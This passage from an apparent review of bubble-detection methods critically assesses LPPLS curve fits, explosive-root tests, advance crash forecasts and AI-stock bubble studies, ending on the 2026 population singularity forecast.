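Brée, Challet and Peirano, in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, trace this to a general property called sloppiness, which means that a model's squared error depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others. They measured how sharply the error curves upward in each direction away from the best fit. In a fit to the log of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index over the 834 days before its 1987 crash, the steepest direction was almost entirely a change in B, and the flattest was almost entirely a change in tc, with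 a small adjustment of the phase. The error curved upward about two billion times more sharply in the steepest direction than in the flattest.

That ratio depends partly on units. Measuring time in years instead of days would by itself make the curvature along tc about 133,000 times larger. So the ratio shows that the fit determines tc poorly compared with B, but we need a simulation to find the error in days.

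### How far off the date can be

Brée and colleagues ran that simulation under favourable conditions. They generated 1,000 series by adding noise of a realistic size to the curve they had fitted to the Hang Seng before the 1987 crash. Each day's gap between price and curve was 94% of the previous day's gap plus a new random shock. The LPPLS formula was therefore true in every series, and they knew the critical time. They fitted each series repeatedly, adding more days of data each time.

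The average of the 1,000 estimates converged to the true date about 60 trading days before that date. But a forecaster has only one series, and the individual estimates had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining. With 60 trading days left, about two-thirds of the estimates fell between 30 and 90 days ahead, and 95% fell between 0 and 120. With 20 days left, 95% fell between 0 and 40 days ahead.

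The interval therefore narrows in proportion to the time left, so the forecast becomes precise only shortly before the bubble ends. The near end of the interval stays at about the present day. With either 60 or 20 days left, a forecaster can't rule out at 95% confidence that the bubble will end tomorrow.

This is close to a best case, because Brée and colleagues chose the 1987 Hang Seng crash for how well the formula fits it compared with other crashes. Parameters from the other crashes gave worse results. They also fitted real prices without the oscillations, and the precision of tc was only slightly worse, so the oscillations seem to contribute little to estimating the date.

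Fits to real data give equally scattered critical times. Grobys lists three estimates from the same daily S&P 500 sample, which ends on 31 December 1986. They put the critical time 109, 158 and 294 trading days after the sample ends, and the crash came 202 trading days after it. The studies used slightly different versions of the formula and slightly different limits on the parameters.

In the monthly data from 1871 to 2022, Grobys also started the search from 500 random sets of parameters, and 263 reached an acceptable solution. Their critical times ranged from about 29 months after the end of the data to 152 years after it, the latest date the search allowed. The squared error of the median fit was only 0.1% larger than that of the best one. The formula can therefore be fitted to 150 years of share prices, which few people would expect to form a single bubble, without any sign in the fit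 that something is wrong.

Petrillo (2024), in *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models*, tested the dating of critical times on series from a different mechanism. The series came from a chaotic system of five equations that physicists first used to study how moving fluids generate magnetic fields. One of its variables stays near zero for long periods, then shoots up and collapses. Petrillo defined the critical time in each of 565 runs as the start of the last fall of at least 15%. The fits used data only until the variable reached a quarter, a third or half of its eventual peak.

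Petrillo compared the fitting method of Filimonov and Sornette with one that first removes an exponential trend from the data. Petrillo rejects the second method because its errors in the critical time tc were about a hundred times larger. The average error of the Filimonov and Sornette method fell slightly when the data ended closer to the collapse, but the differences between the three stopping points were not statistically significant.

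Petrillo interprets this as an answer to Feigenbaum, whose result for 1987 disappeared when he left out the final year. The answer is weak because errors that were equally large at all three stopping points would give the same result. Petrillo reports the significance of the differences but not the size of the errors. The variable may also climb so quickly that little time passes between a quarter and half of the peak. Every run contains a collapse, so the experiment cannot measure false alarms, and Petrillo acknowledges that the collapses are extreme compared with financial crashes. The study supports using one fitting method over another more than it supports the model's forecasts.

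### Answers that depend on the window

Since small changes in the data can move tc a long way, the choice of window matters. Chang and Feigenbaum fitted the formula to the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash with two different start dates:

| Start of data | tc | m | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 23 June 1988 | 0.32 | 14.7 |
| January 1983 | 20 October 1987 | 0.58 | 5.7 |

The fit with the later start puts the critical time one day after the crash, and the fit from 1980 puts it eight months after. The 1980 fit also implies a negative crash hazard, which is a good reason to reject it. But the usual limits on ω, 6 to 13, would reject both fits. The older limits, 4.8 to 7.9, would keep the later-start fit.

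The choice of window can also affect whether the analyst reports a bubble. A fit that barely passes the filters may fail them after a small change in the data, and Brée and colleagues note that adding or deleting a single data point sometimes reverses the diagnosis.

The usual remedy is to fit many windows, and researchers often report the range that contains the middle 60% of the critical times. This is better than relying on one fit, because a wide spread reveals the instability. However, Brée and colleagues argue that the spread isn't guaranteed to reflect the real uncertainty. The windows share most of their data, so a chance run of gains can pull tc forward in most of them at once, giving similar wrong dates. The published ranges were narrower than those in the simulation, where the formula was exactly right, so they were probably too narrow.

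### Better fits and honest intervals

The reformulated calibration described earlier solves the search problem fairly well. In the Shanghai data, Filimonov and Sornette needed no more than 20 local searches to find all the competing solutions, which usually came with poor fits. But the error rises no faster around the best fit than it did before, so many other critical dates still fit almost as well.

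Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, therefore replace the single date with an interval. They start from E(tc), the squared error of the best fit for each possible tc. With n prices, the relative likelihood of that date is

(smallest error / E(tc))^(n/2)

The best date scores 1, and the interval contains every date that scores above 0.05. With 100 prices, these are the dates whose squared error is within about 6% of the smallest.

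This simple version treats m, ω and the other parameters as known, so it can make the date look more certain than it is. The modified version multiplies each score by a correction for the uncertainty in those parameters. It also smooths the scores, which leaves fewer competing peaks. Filimonov and colleagues then combine the results from windows of about 100 to 750 days, and report that the method worked on synthetic prices and three historical bubbles.

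The example of the Shanghai market in 2015 illustrates both the problem and the limits of filtering. The index peaked on 12 June and then fell 32% by 8 July. The best fit to the 180 days up to the peak put the critical time in the second week of July, when the fall had already reached its first low. A second fit put it on 18 June, six days after the peak, and its squared error was only about 1% larger. The likelihood ratio between the two fits was 1.56, too small to justify choosing one over the other.

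The filters would have discarded the second fit, whose date was closer to the actual peak, because its ω of 5.85 was just below the limit of 6. Filimonov and colleagues call this way of choosing between fits "not fully satisfactory", partly because the limits come from past bubbles that researchers had fitted with less reliable methods. Both fits also failed the strict requirement of a positive hazard and passed only a relaxed version. Filimonov and colleagues justify the relaxed version by arguing that real crashes take weeks or months, while the theory assumes a single jump.

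An interval containing both dates describes the uncertainty better than either fit. But the likelihood formula assumes that the gaps between prices and the fitted curve are independent from day to day. In the simulation by Brée and colleagues, which was modelled on the Hang Seng, each gap kept 94% of the previous one. With that much persistence, 100 daily gaps give about as much information about their average as 3 independent ones. Intervals from the formula are therefore probably still too narrow, unless the analyst also models the persistence.

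## What the tests find in past markets

Nobody can observe a bubble directly, because fundamental value is unobservable. An analyst who says that a price was too high relies on a forecast of payouts and a discount rate, and a critic can always reply that the forecast was wrong instead. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, call this the joint-test problem, because every test for mispricing also tests the valuation model behind it.

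Researchers who run these tests on real markets therefore judge them mainly by whether the dates match famous episodes. This standard is lenient because the booms people remember are mostly those that ended badly. It measures how many of those a test detects, but provides little information about alarms in forgotten booms.

### The 1990s Nasdaq

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, rose from 549 in January 1990 to 5,049 on 10 March 2000, then fell to 1,108 by October 2002. Phillips, Wu and Yu applied the SADF test to data from 1973 to 2005. According to *Dissecting the dot-com bubble in the 1990s NASDAQ* (Fan, 2022), they dated the start of the explosive episode to July 1995 and its end to between September 2000 and March 2001.

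The dating rule uses only data up to the month being tested, so an analyst running the test at the time would have had an alarm in July 1995. The alarm would have come four years and eight months before the peak, and 17 months before Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked in a speech whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices.

This is early for a detector, but it would have been a poor signal to sell. Fan cites a calculation by DeLong and Magin that money invested in the Nasdaq in August 1995 earned an average real return of 9.3% a year until November 2005, despite the crash. At that rate, it grew to about two and a half times its original value in real terms.

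The start date also depends on the method. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) use a test that allows for persistent changes in volatility and date the start to April 1995. Fan reports that Cuñado and colleagues, using weekly data, found a bubble only after June 1998. Economic historians have also proposed both 1995 and 1998.

Fan argues that both dates are partly right. An index combines shares that may boom at different times, so Fan tested most of the Nasdaq's shares one by one. Fan found that the boom consisted of several overlapping episodes, with two separate starting dates for internet shares.

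### US shares since 1871

Phillips and colleagues applied the GSADF test to the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio, using monthly data from January 1871 to December 2010. The statistic was 4.21, above the 1% critical value of 3.31. It came from the window between April 1976 and June 1999, which covers most of the long rise in share prices before 2000. The table lists the episodes after 1900 that they name and whether share prices were rising or falling when each began.

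| Episode | Dates | Prices at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Banking panic of 1907 | September 1907 to February 1908 | Falling |
| 1917 crash | August 1917 to April 1918 | Falling |
| Boom before the 1929 crash | November 1928 to September 1929 | Rising |
| Postwar boom | September 1954 to April 1956 | Rising |
| 1974 crash | July to December 1974 | Falling |
| Boom before Black Monday | March 1986 to September 1987 | Rising |
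| Dot-com boom | July 1995 to August 2001 | Rising |
| Subprime crisis | October 2008 to April 2009 | Falling |

The older SADF dating found only two episodes in the 140 years, from October 1879 to April 1880 and from July 1997 to August 2001. Its windows all start in 1871, so the earlier booms and collapses hide most of the later ones and delay detection of the dot-com boom by two years. A version that restarts after each episode found two after 1900, the dot-com boom and the 2008 crisis. A CUSUM monitor found the 1929 and dot-com episodes. The dot-com boom is the only episode that all four procedures found.

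The list also changes with the settings. Including three ψ terms instead of none added two episodes, from December 1945 to July 1946 and from November 1969 to December 1970. Requiring an episode to last more than twelve months left only three, in 1954–56, 1986–87 and 1995–2001, and so excluded the eleven-month boom before the 1929 crash. An analyst who knows the history will naturally prefer settings that keep 1929, which makes the agreement with history less informative.

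Chance could account for some of the shorter episodes. At a 5% false-alarm rate for each month, a bubble-free series would spend about 66 months above the line between 1901 and 2010. The seven named episodes other than the dot-com boom lasted 78 months in total. Some of them may still be real, since chance would not necessarily place them next to known crises, but 110 years contain many crises to match. The dot-com boom alone lasted 74 months, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

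According to *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, the bubbles that the physicists Johansen and Sornette studied include US ones that ended in 1929, 1937, 1962 and 1987. Phillips and colleagues name neither the 1937 nor the 1962 bubble.

### Why crashes set off the alarm

Half of the episodes in the table began while prices were falling. An accelerating fall has a positive slope in the regression, just as an accelerating rise does, so the tests can flag a panic as explosive. A steady fall has a slope of 0, and a slowing fall has a negative slope.

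Phillips and colleagues regard the detection of collapses as a strength of their method, and suggest that crashes in other markets can spread to the S&P 500. They also criticize the older SADF dating procedure for missing the subprime crisis. But the S&P 500 had peaked in October 2007, a year before the BSADF alarm. An alarm at that point may help measure a panic, but it doesn't warn of a bubble in share prices. As a test for such a bubble, the older procedure was arguably right not to signal one.

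Checking the direction of the series solves the problem, but it halves the number of bubbles in the table, leaving four alarms. The 1929 alarm came 10 months before the market's peak, the 1986 alarm 19 months before the 1987 crash, and the 1995 alarm 56 months before the Nasdaq's peak. No famous crash followed the 1954 alarm.

### When fundamentals are explosive too

A rising ratio of price to dividends is good evidence of a bubble only if current dividends are a reasonable guide to future ones. Fan argues that they were a bad guide for the Nasdaq, because 72% of the shares in the sample, and 91% of the information technology shares, paid no dividends. A test based on dividends in effect assigns these companies no value, although investors could reasonably expect some of them to pay dividends later, so the test is biased towards finding a bubble.

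Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show that a new technology can make fundamental value itself explosive. In their model, the log of the fundamental price is the log of the current dividend, plus a constant, plus a technology term:

T(t) = δ(t+1) + ρ × δ(t+2) + ρ² × δ(t+3) + …

Here δ is the extra dividend growth that the technology brings each year, and ρ is a discount factor (not the root), which is about 0.97 for US shares. Before the extra growth arrives, δ is 0 and T grows by a factor of 1/ρ, or about 1.03, each year. In the same model, a bubble must be expected to grow by exactly that factor, so T and the bubble have the same root.

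A simpler case shows the effect. Suppose investors learn that a technology will add 0.10 a year to the log of dividends for five years, starting ten years from now. T is 0.35 today and reaches 0.47 just before the extra growth starts, so the ratio of price to dividends is 41% above its usual value today and 60% above it after ten years. The ratio rises at an increasing pace over those ten years, then falls back to normal over the next five as dividends catch up, although nobody overpaid. The price itself need not fall, which would distinguish this case from a burst bubble, but only in hindsight.

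Chen and colleagues simulated markets with a technology shock and no bubble, using settings based on postwar US shares. The 5% test reported a bubble in 93% of samples when run on log prices with the trend removed, and in 100% when run on the price-dividend ratio. These rates may not carry over to actual technology booms, because investors in the model know the whole path of extra growth in advance, while real investors have to guess and their guesses change. But the simulations do show that a rejection alone can't establish a bubble.

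To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimate how prices related to productivity, patents and investment in information technology before the boom. They subtract the part of the price that these measures explain and run the test on the rest. For the Nasdaq, the adjusted test found an explosive episode only from December 1999 to March 2000. Without the adjustment, the test gave a brief signal in May 1996 and found a main episode from November 1999 to March 2000.

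| Study | Series | Start of the main dot-com episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and Wells | Nasdaq, allowing for changing volatility | April 1995 |
| Phillips, Wu and Yu | Nasdaq | July 1995 |
| Phillips and colleagues, BSADF | S&P 500 price-dividend ratio | July 1995 |
| Phillips and colleagues, SADF | S&P 500 price-dividend ratio | July 1997 |
| Cuñado and colleagues | Nasdaq, weekly | After June 1998 |
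| Chen and colleagues, before adjustment | Nasdaq | November 1999 |
| Chen and colleagues, after adjustment | Nasdaq | December 1999 |

The dates for the best-known bubble of recent decades differ by more than four and a half years. The studies use different series and samples, so they need not agree exactly. But it matters greatly to a regulator whether the warning came almost five years before the peak or three months before it.

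Adjusting for the technology measures may remove part of the bubble, because a boom in share prices can encourage companies to invest in technology and file patents. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as robust and a negative one as much weaker evidence. They also report that the relationship between prices and these measures changed in both the dot-com era and the recent one.

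The European carbon market, where companies trade allowances to emit carbon dioxide, raises a similar problem. In March 2018, the EU adopted a reform that would cancel some allowances from 2023, and the price rose from about €10 a tonne to €25 by the end of the year. In *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices*, Friedrich, Fries and colleagues (2019) applied BSADF dating to weekly prices from January 2008 to October 2018. The method dated the start of a long explosive episode to the month of the reform.

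They then looked for explosive behaviour in the usual influences on the carbon price, such as coal, gas and oil prices and the stock market. None showed any at that time, so they concluded that the reform had probably set off speculation. They also fitted a model of the odds of a crash, under which a bubble would probably collapse within a year. The price levelled off instead. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that traders' beliefs about the reform had settled or that a collapse was overdue.

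The comparison with fuel prices rules out one kind of fundamental cause, but the reform itself was another. It would reduce the future supply of allowances by an amount that nobody yet knew, and expecting such a cut can raise the price today even if coal prices stay the same. A test for explosive fundamentals covers only the fundamentals that someone has measured, and the most important one here was this expectation. The bubble test correctly detected a sudden change in the market, but it can't show whether traders overreacted.

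### Shares exposed to AI

Researchers have applied these tests to AI-related shares and reached different conclusions. Most of them studied the "Magnificent Seven": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) finds bubbles between December 2022 and January 2025 in the Nasdaq index and in all of the seven except Apple. *From Innovation to Speculation*, by the same researchers, finds that the exuberance is concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

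Sarkar and Wells argue that the older test marks too many AI shares as exuberant because it ignores changes in volatility. Their procedure also uses different thresholds for the start and end of an episode, because a price that has already been through an explosive phase no longer behaves like a random walk. They date an episode in Nvidia from January to August 2024 and one in Tesla from June 2020 to March 2021, and find especially strong signs of a bubble in Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC in the current boom. Nvidia's price did not fall lastingly when its episode ended. The shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, three months after the episode ended.

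After adjusting for technology, Chen and colleagues find no explosive behaviour in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025 as a whole, though some signals remain for two companies, Tesla and Apple. Yet Apple is the only company in which Basele and colleagues find no bubble. The studies cover different periods and ask slightly different questions, but comparing them would give an investor little help in identifying which shares were in a bubble.

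Wang and Chen propose diagnostics for AI shares but do not run the tests. They stress that an explosive price may reflect explosive earnings, especially in a young technology. Nvidia, for example, reported $81.6 billion of revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. They therefore recommend testing ratios such as price to sales, or the gap between the log price and the log of an estimated fundamental value. If a share price rises eightfold while its estimated value rises sixfold, this gap grows by only 0.29.

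This is sensible, but it can hide a bubble that has spread to earnings. Chipmakers' sales depend on spending by technology companies, and some of that spending depends on optimism about AI. If the optimism is excessive, both the price and the sales are too high and their ratio may look normal. Wang and Chen raise this possibility when they list circular demand as a risk. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market, naming AI applications with thin profits, speculative data centres and highly valued private companies. They base that conclusion on their reading of revenue, investment and valuations, and the tests contribute little to it. Many of the businesses they worry about most have no daily share price to test.

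### LPPLS fits before known crashes

Brée and Joseph tested the LPPLS model on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. They counted a crash whenever the index reached its highest level in 262 weekdays and then fell by at least 25% within 60 weekdays. Eleven crashes met this rule, including all eight that Johansen and Sornette had studied and one in 1981 that they had left out. A rule strict enough to exclude the 1981 crash would also have excluded three of their eight.

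For seven of the eleven, Brée and Joseph accept the best fit's values of m and ω as within the previously published ranges for bubbles. The exceptions were 1973, 1980, 1981 and 2000. A strict count would give five, because the 1971 fit has an ω of 4.30, below the stated minimum of 4.80, and the 1989 fit has an m of 0.52, just above the maximum of 0.51.

The researchers had set the ranges after looking at earlier crashes, including the original eight, so those crashes would be expected to pass. Only the crashes of 1981, 2000 and 2007 are new cases, and of these only 2007 passed. The best fit for 2000 had an m of 1.00 and put the critical time 290 days ahead. Because Brée and Joseph fitted the index itself, not its logarithm, an m of 1.00 makes the trend a straight line with no acceleration.

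The 2007 fit used data up to the day the index peaked, 30 October, and put the critical time one day later. Nobody knew on 30 October that the rise was over. A forecaster would have been fitting curves throughout the four and a half years of the boom, and the study does not show what dates those fits would have given. It also covers only periods that ended in a crash, so it can't show how often the same ranges appear in periods that didn't.

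*Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets*, a study of the Tehran stock market, is a recent example of the same problem. It fits the model to two rallies that had already collapsed, with falls of about 42% from 2020 and 23% in 2023, and presents the results as evidence that bubbles follow universal laws. For the 2020 crash, the main fits use data up to 9 August, the date of the crash. Their critical times range from 3 to 22 September, and the study's preferred fit gives the latest date, more than six weeks after the crash. The theory allows a crash before the critical time, but a fit that uses data up to the crash date has little value as a forecast.

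The study's separate check on the oscillations also provides weak support. In 2020, 27% of artificial series with short-term persistence had an oscillation at least as strong as the real one, as did 19% of series with very large random jumps. In 2023, the figures were 13% and 16%. The strongest oscillation in the 2020 check had an ω of about 1.3, compared with 9.9 for the preferred curve, so the check doesn't confirm the oscillation that the model fitted.

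Choosing two known crashes guarantees that every fit precedes a crash. A fair test would fit the model to all the strong rallies in one or more markets and compare those that crashed with those that didn't. Researchers may also be more likely to publish good fits than bad ones, in which case a collection of single-market successes would overstate the evidence for the model.

### How often sharp run-ups end in a crash

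A bubble test is useful only if it warns of crashes better than a large price rise alone does. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, identified 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of a US industry at least doubled within two years, both outright and relative to the market. In 21 of them (53%), prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years. Wang and Chen point out that, in this research, sharp run-ups made a crash more likely but did not necessarily lower average returns, because prices that don't crash can keep rising.

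An explosive-root test would probably flag most of these run-ups whether or not they crashed. Suppose it flagged 18 of the 21 that crashed and 14 of the 19 that didn't. An alarm would then raise the probability of a crash only from 53% to 56%. If the test instead flagged only 5 of the 19 that didn't crash, an alarm would raise the probability to 78%.

The S&P 500 record allows a rough comparison with run-ups alone. Four of the test's alarms began while prices were rising. The 1928 and 1986 alarms came less than two years before a crash, the 1995 alarm came much earlier, and no famous crash followed the 1954 alarm. Two out of four is close to the 53% for run-ups alone, even though this count uses a looser definition of a crash that includes the 1987 fall of less than 40%. Four cases are too few to show that the test adds nothing, but they provide no evidence that it predicts crashes better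 than the run-up itself.

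## Forecasts published before the outcome

Researchers who fitted curves to the 1987 and 2000 crashes already knew when the crashes came. They could try several start dates, filters and versions of the formula and keep the combination that came closest to the actual date, often without meaning to cheat. Someone who publishes a date in advance can't do this, and also has to choose markets without knowing whether they will crash. A few good advance forecasts are therefore better evidence than many good fits to past crashes.

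To have advance forecasts scored fairly, the forecaster has to disclose all of them, because out of twenty guesses a few will look good by luck. Each forecast has to specify a range of dates and how large a fall would count. The scorer also has to compare the hits with those of a simple rule, because falls are common. A random walk with no trend and an annual volatility of 20%, roughly that of a share index, drops at least 11% from a peak in about 70% of six-month periods, so a forecast of such a fall within six months will usually be right.

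### Sealed forecasts at ETH Zurich

The Financial Crisis Observatory, Sornette's research group at ETH Zurich, made the most careful attempt to record bubble forecasts in advance. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) aimed to test whether an analyst can diagnose a bubble before it ends, and whether forecasts of its end date beat chance. They wrote each forecast in a private document and published only its hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. A public server stamped the date. Six months later they released the documents, so anyone could recalculate the hashes and check that the text had not changed. This stopped the group from editing its forecasts or dropping bad ones unnoticed.

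Each week they scanned thousands of price series and picked those with the strongest LPPLS signatures. For Brazil's Ibovespa share index, for example, 69 of 212 data windows gave an acceptable fit. They used the 20% and 80% quantiles of the critical times from the fits, including fits to resampled data, as a 60% interval for when the bubble would end. The table shows the first four forecasts.

| Asset | 60% interval | What followed, up to late April 2010 |
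|---|---|---|
| Ibovespa | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | The rise became a plateau, and the largest fall was 11% |
| Merrill Lynch euro corporate bond index | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had already slowed from 20% to 9.1% a year, and the largest fall was 0.7% |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall began inside the interval |
| Cotton futures | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall began inside the interval, then the price rebounded |

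The group counted Ibovespa and gold as successes. It concluded that the bond bubble had ended just before the forecast, and that cotton was still in a bubble. MIT Technology Review (2010) called the Ibovespa and gold forecasts an "impressive result by anybody's standards". Silvio Borner, an economist at Basel University, told the news service Swissinfo that Sornette may have gone too far in interpreting the results.

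Borner had a point, because the group had not defined success in advance, as it acknowledged. After the six months, it looked at the largest fall, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate. For Ibovespa, these measures gave different results. The largest fall, 11%, came about two weeks after even the wider 90% interval had closed, so the forecast missed by that measure. The group counted the forecast as a hit because the share of rising days peaked inside the interval and the growth rate dropped to near zero there. But it calculated the growth rate over centred windows of 120 and 180 days, which are far too wide to place a change inside a 33-day interval.

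Gold and cotton both began to fall within the time intervals forecast for them. However, the 60% interval for gold covered 64% of the days between the forecast and the scoring date, and the one for cotton covered 60%, so a fall that began on a random day in that period would have had about a 60% chance of landing inside each interval.

Gold's bubble may not have ended when the group reported, on 3 May 2010, that gold had left its bubble regime. The second round of the experiment, by Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010), used data up to 12 May and again listed gold as a bubble, this time priced in Swiss francs. Geraskin and Fantazzini date the burst to December 2009, while Grobys (2025), in *Magnificent 7*, dates the crash to August 2011. All these studies use the same model.

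The second round named seven bubbles and gave end dates for four: palladium, platinum, the Nasdaq and an index of US property shares. The third round (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010) named 27 bubbles and gave end dates for 25. Its 60% intervals for those dates ranged from one day for cotton (12 to 13 November 2010) to ten weeks for F5 Networks, a maker of network equipment. Of the 90% intervals, 23 began on or before 10 November, the last day of data. This matches the simulations described earlier, in which the start of the interval stays at about the present day.

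In May 2011 the group scored its own forecasts −1, 0 or 1, marks it called "somewhat subjective". It gave the top mark to 24 of the 27 bubble diagnoses and to at least 15 of the 25 end dates. It gave the lowest mark to the end dates for Taiwan's share index, Starbucks and the equipment-rental company United Rentals.

By the group's own marking, about 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data. These aren't 25 separate results, because the list includes the Nasdaq-100, the Nasdaq Computer index, an internet share index and several commodities, which tend to fall together. Predicting a fall in every asset that week would have produced many of the same hits. I would count the whole round as a handful of independent forecasts at most.

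Cotton appeared in all three rounds. The first forecast put the end of its bubble in early 2010, the second identified a bubble but gave no end date, and the third put the end in November 2010. A forecaster who keeps predicting the end of a long boom will eventually be right, so a fair score has to count the premature predictions as misses.

None of the three rounds included a control group, such as assets that had risen just as fast without an LPPLS signature, so the experiment can't show that the signature predicted outcomes better than the fast rise alone. CXO Advisory, an investment-research site, made a related objection, that nobody had shown investors could profit from bubble forecasts of this kind.

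### Calls on Shanghai shares and Japanese bonds

The group made its best single forecast a few months before the experiment. On 10 July 2009, when the Shanghai Composite index was up 65% for the year, Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues predicted in *The Chinese Equity Bubble* (2009) that it would most likely crash between 17 and 27 July, and gave a wider interval of 10 July to 10 August. According to *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010), Chinese shares had their steepest drop since November 2008 on 29 July, recovered to a peak on 4 August, and then fell heavily over the following weeks.

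Both dates fall outside the narrow interval and inside the wide one. The forecast was public, named one market and came within days of a real turning point, which makes it much stronger evidence than a fit to a past crash. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (2009) gives the narrow interval a 60% probability and the wide one 80%, but both figures come from just ten fits that differ only in their start dates, and the wide interval is the range of all ten.

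Sornette and his co-authors also claim to have forecast the peaks in US house prices in 2006 and in the oil price in July 2008. Their forecast for the earlier Chinese bubble, which ended in 2007, is harder to credit, because they announced it only at a hedge-fund conference in Stockholm that October. Their *Clarifications* lists further cases, including property in Las Vegas and a long decline in Japanese shares. A list that forecasters compile from their own work does not show how many of their forecasts failed.

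One early failure became public when Laloux, Potters and colleagues described it in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*. They wrote that a log-periodic analysis had predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds in May 1995, but the crash did not come and "only a delicate trading back" avoided losses. Johansen, one of the model's creators, disputed this in *Comment on "Are financial crashes predictable?"*. He gave the forecast date as about 19 August 1995 and argued that bond prices did undergo an unusually large decline, though he conceded that it was too slow to be a crash in the conventional sense.

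In their *Reply to Johansen's comment*, Laloux and colleagues accepted that the forecast was for August. They had heard about it in May and confused the two months. But they objected to calling a gradual decline a crash after the event, and pointed out that the trading was delicate because no crash in the usual sense had occurred. I think they have the stronger argument. Johansen's reading is consistent with the theory, but a forecast that a crash, a slow decline or a plateau can all fulfil is very hard to prove wrong.

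### Seven technology shares in 2025

Grobys applied the LPPLS model to daily prices of the Magnificent Seven from May 2016 to 17 January 2025. He reported significant bubble signatures in Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and none in Meta, Nvidia or Tesla. The fitted critical time was mid-February 2025 for Alphabet and between 15 May and 9 June 2025 for Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

He submitted the study on 1 February and then followed the prices until 13 April, when the journal's first decision arrived.

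| Share | Bubble signature | Largest fall from 31 January to 13 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | 28.7% |
| Amazon | Yes | 28.3% |
| Apple | Yes | 26.9% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 14.6% |
| Meta | No | 26.8% |
| Nvidia | No | 21.5% |
| Tesla | No | 45.2% |

Grobys reads these falls as support for the model, but the four shares with a signature fell by 25% on average, less than the 31% average for the three without one. These results give no reason to think the signature helped identify the fragile shares, though seven shares are too few to show that it is a sign of safety.

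The timing doesn't support the forecasts either. The model allows a crash before the critical time, so a fall in April is compatible with a date in May or June. But Grobys stopped scoring a month before the earliest of the three later dates. Most of the shares reached their low on 8 April, days after the US government announced sweeping tariffs, a kind of outside shock that the model doesn't cover. By the end of June the S&P 500 and Microsoft were both at record highs.

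Grobys reports two earlier misses. Using S&P 500 data up to the end of 2007, he estimated a critical time of August 2011, almost three years after the October 2008 crash. Using gold prices up to September 2006, he estimated March 2007, more than four years before the peak. He attributes both misses to external factors. That may be right, but by the same standard, hits that depended on outside events should not count as successes, and the fall of April 2025 would be the clearest example.

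He also argues that the fall spread from the seven companies to the rest of the market. They made up about 34% of the S&P 500 and fell by 27% on average, which would have lowered the index by only 9.4% if other shares had held steady. The index fell by 17.5%. A tariff shock that hit all companies at once would produce the same gap.

The signatures were weak from the start. Grobys tested the gaps between prices and fitted curves against the usual 1% critical value of −3.43. The strongest result, Microsoft's −4.13, passes that test but misses the threshold of about −5.2 that he found appropriate for such gaps in his own simulations in *Log-periodicity*. The standard filters would also have rejected all four fits, since every ω is below 6. For Apple and Microsoft, m is 0.98 and 1.00, so the fitted curves are close to plain exponential growth, and the critical time has almost no meaning.

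Grobys refitted the Amazon curve 20 times, each time dropping another 20 days from the start of the data. In 18 of the 20 fits, the critical time was exactly 121 trading days after the end of the sample. That is probably the edge of the range the program searched, in which case the data did not determine the date.

### House-price alarms

Explosive-root tests give no end date, so it is fair to judge them by what prices did after an alarm. Their best-known real-time use is in housing. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas publish exuberance indicators for more than 20 countries, based on BSADF statistics for inflation-adjusted house prices and price-to-income ratios. In March 2022, Dallas Fed researchers and co-authors reported signs of a developing US housing bubble, partly because the price-to-rent ratio had become explosive.

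US house prices fell by a few percent in the second half of 2022 and were back at record highs by late 2023. Inflation-adjusted prices fell further, but far less than they did after 2006. The alarm correctly signaled that prices could not keep rising at their 2021 pace, but anyone who took it as a forecast of a crash was wrong. This single episode is weak evidence about how often such alarms fail.

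Real-time alarms can also change when analysts rerun the test later, even though the BSADF statistic for a given quarter uses only data up to that quarter. Statistical agencies revise house prices and incomes, and the usual rule for the minimum window depends on the length of the whole sample. The rule gives 19 quarters for a sample of 100 and 27 for a sample of 200, so an analyst who reruns the test years later without fixing the window drops the shortest windows, and an early or brief alarm may disappear. Judging the indicators as forecasts therefore requires the values that researchers published at the time.

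### The population singularity of November 2026

The best-known singularity forecast is about world population, not markets. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data and found that the fitted curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In October 2026, a month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the world population "remains finite".

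A simplified version of the curve shows when the data diverged from it. World population was about 3 billion in 1960, roughly 66.5 years before the curve's singularity, so a hyperbola through that point gives a population of about 200 billion divided by the number of years left.

| Population | Year on the curve | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1976 | 1974 |
| 5 billion | 1986 | 1987 |
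| 6 billion | 1993 | 1999 |
| 7 billion | 1998 | 2011 |
| 8 billion | 2001 | 2022 |

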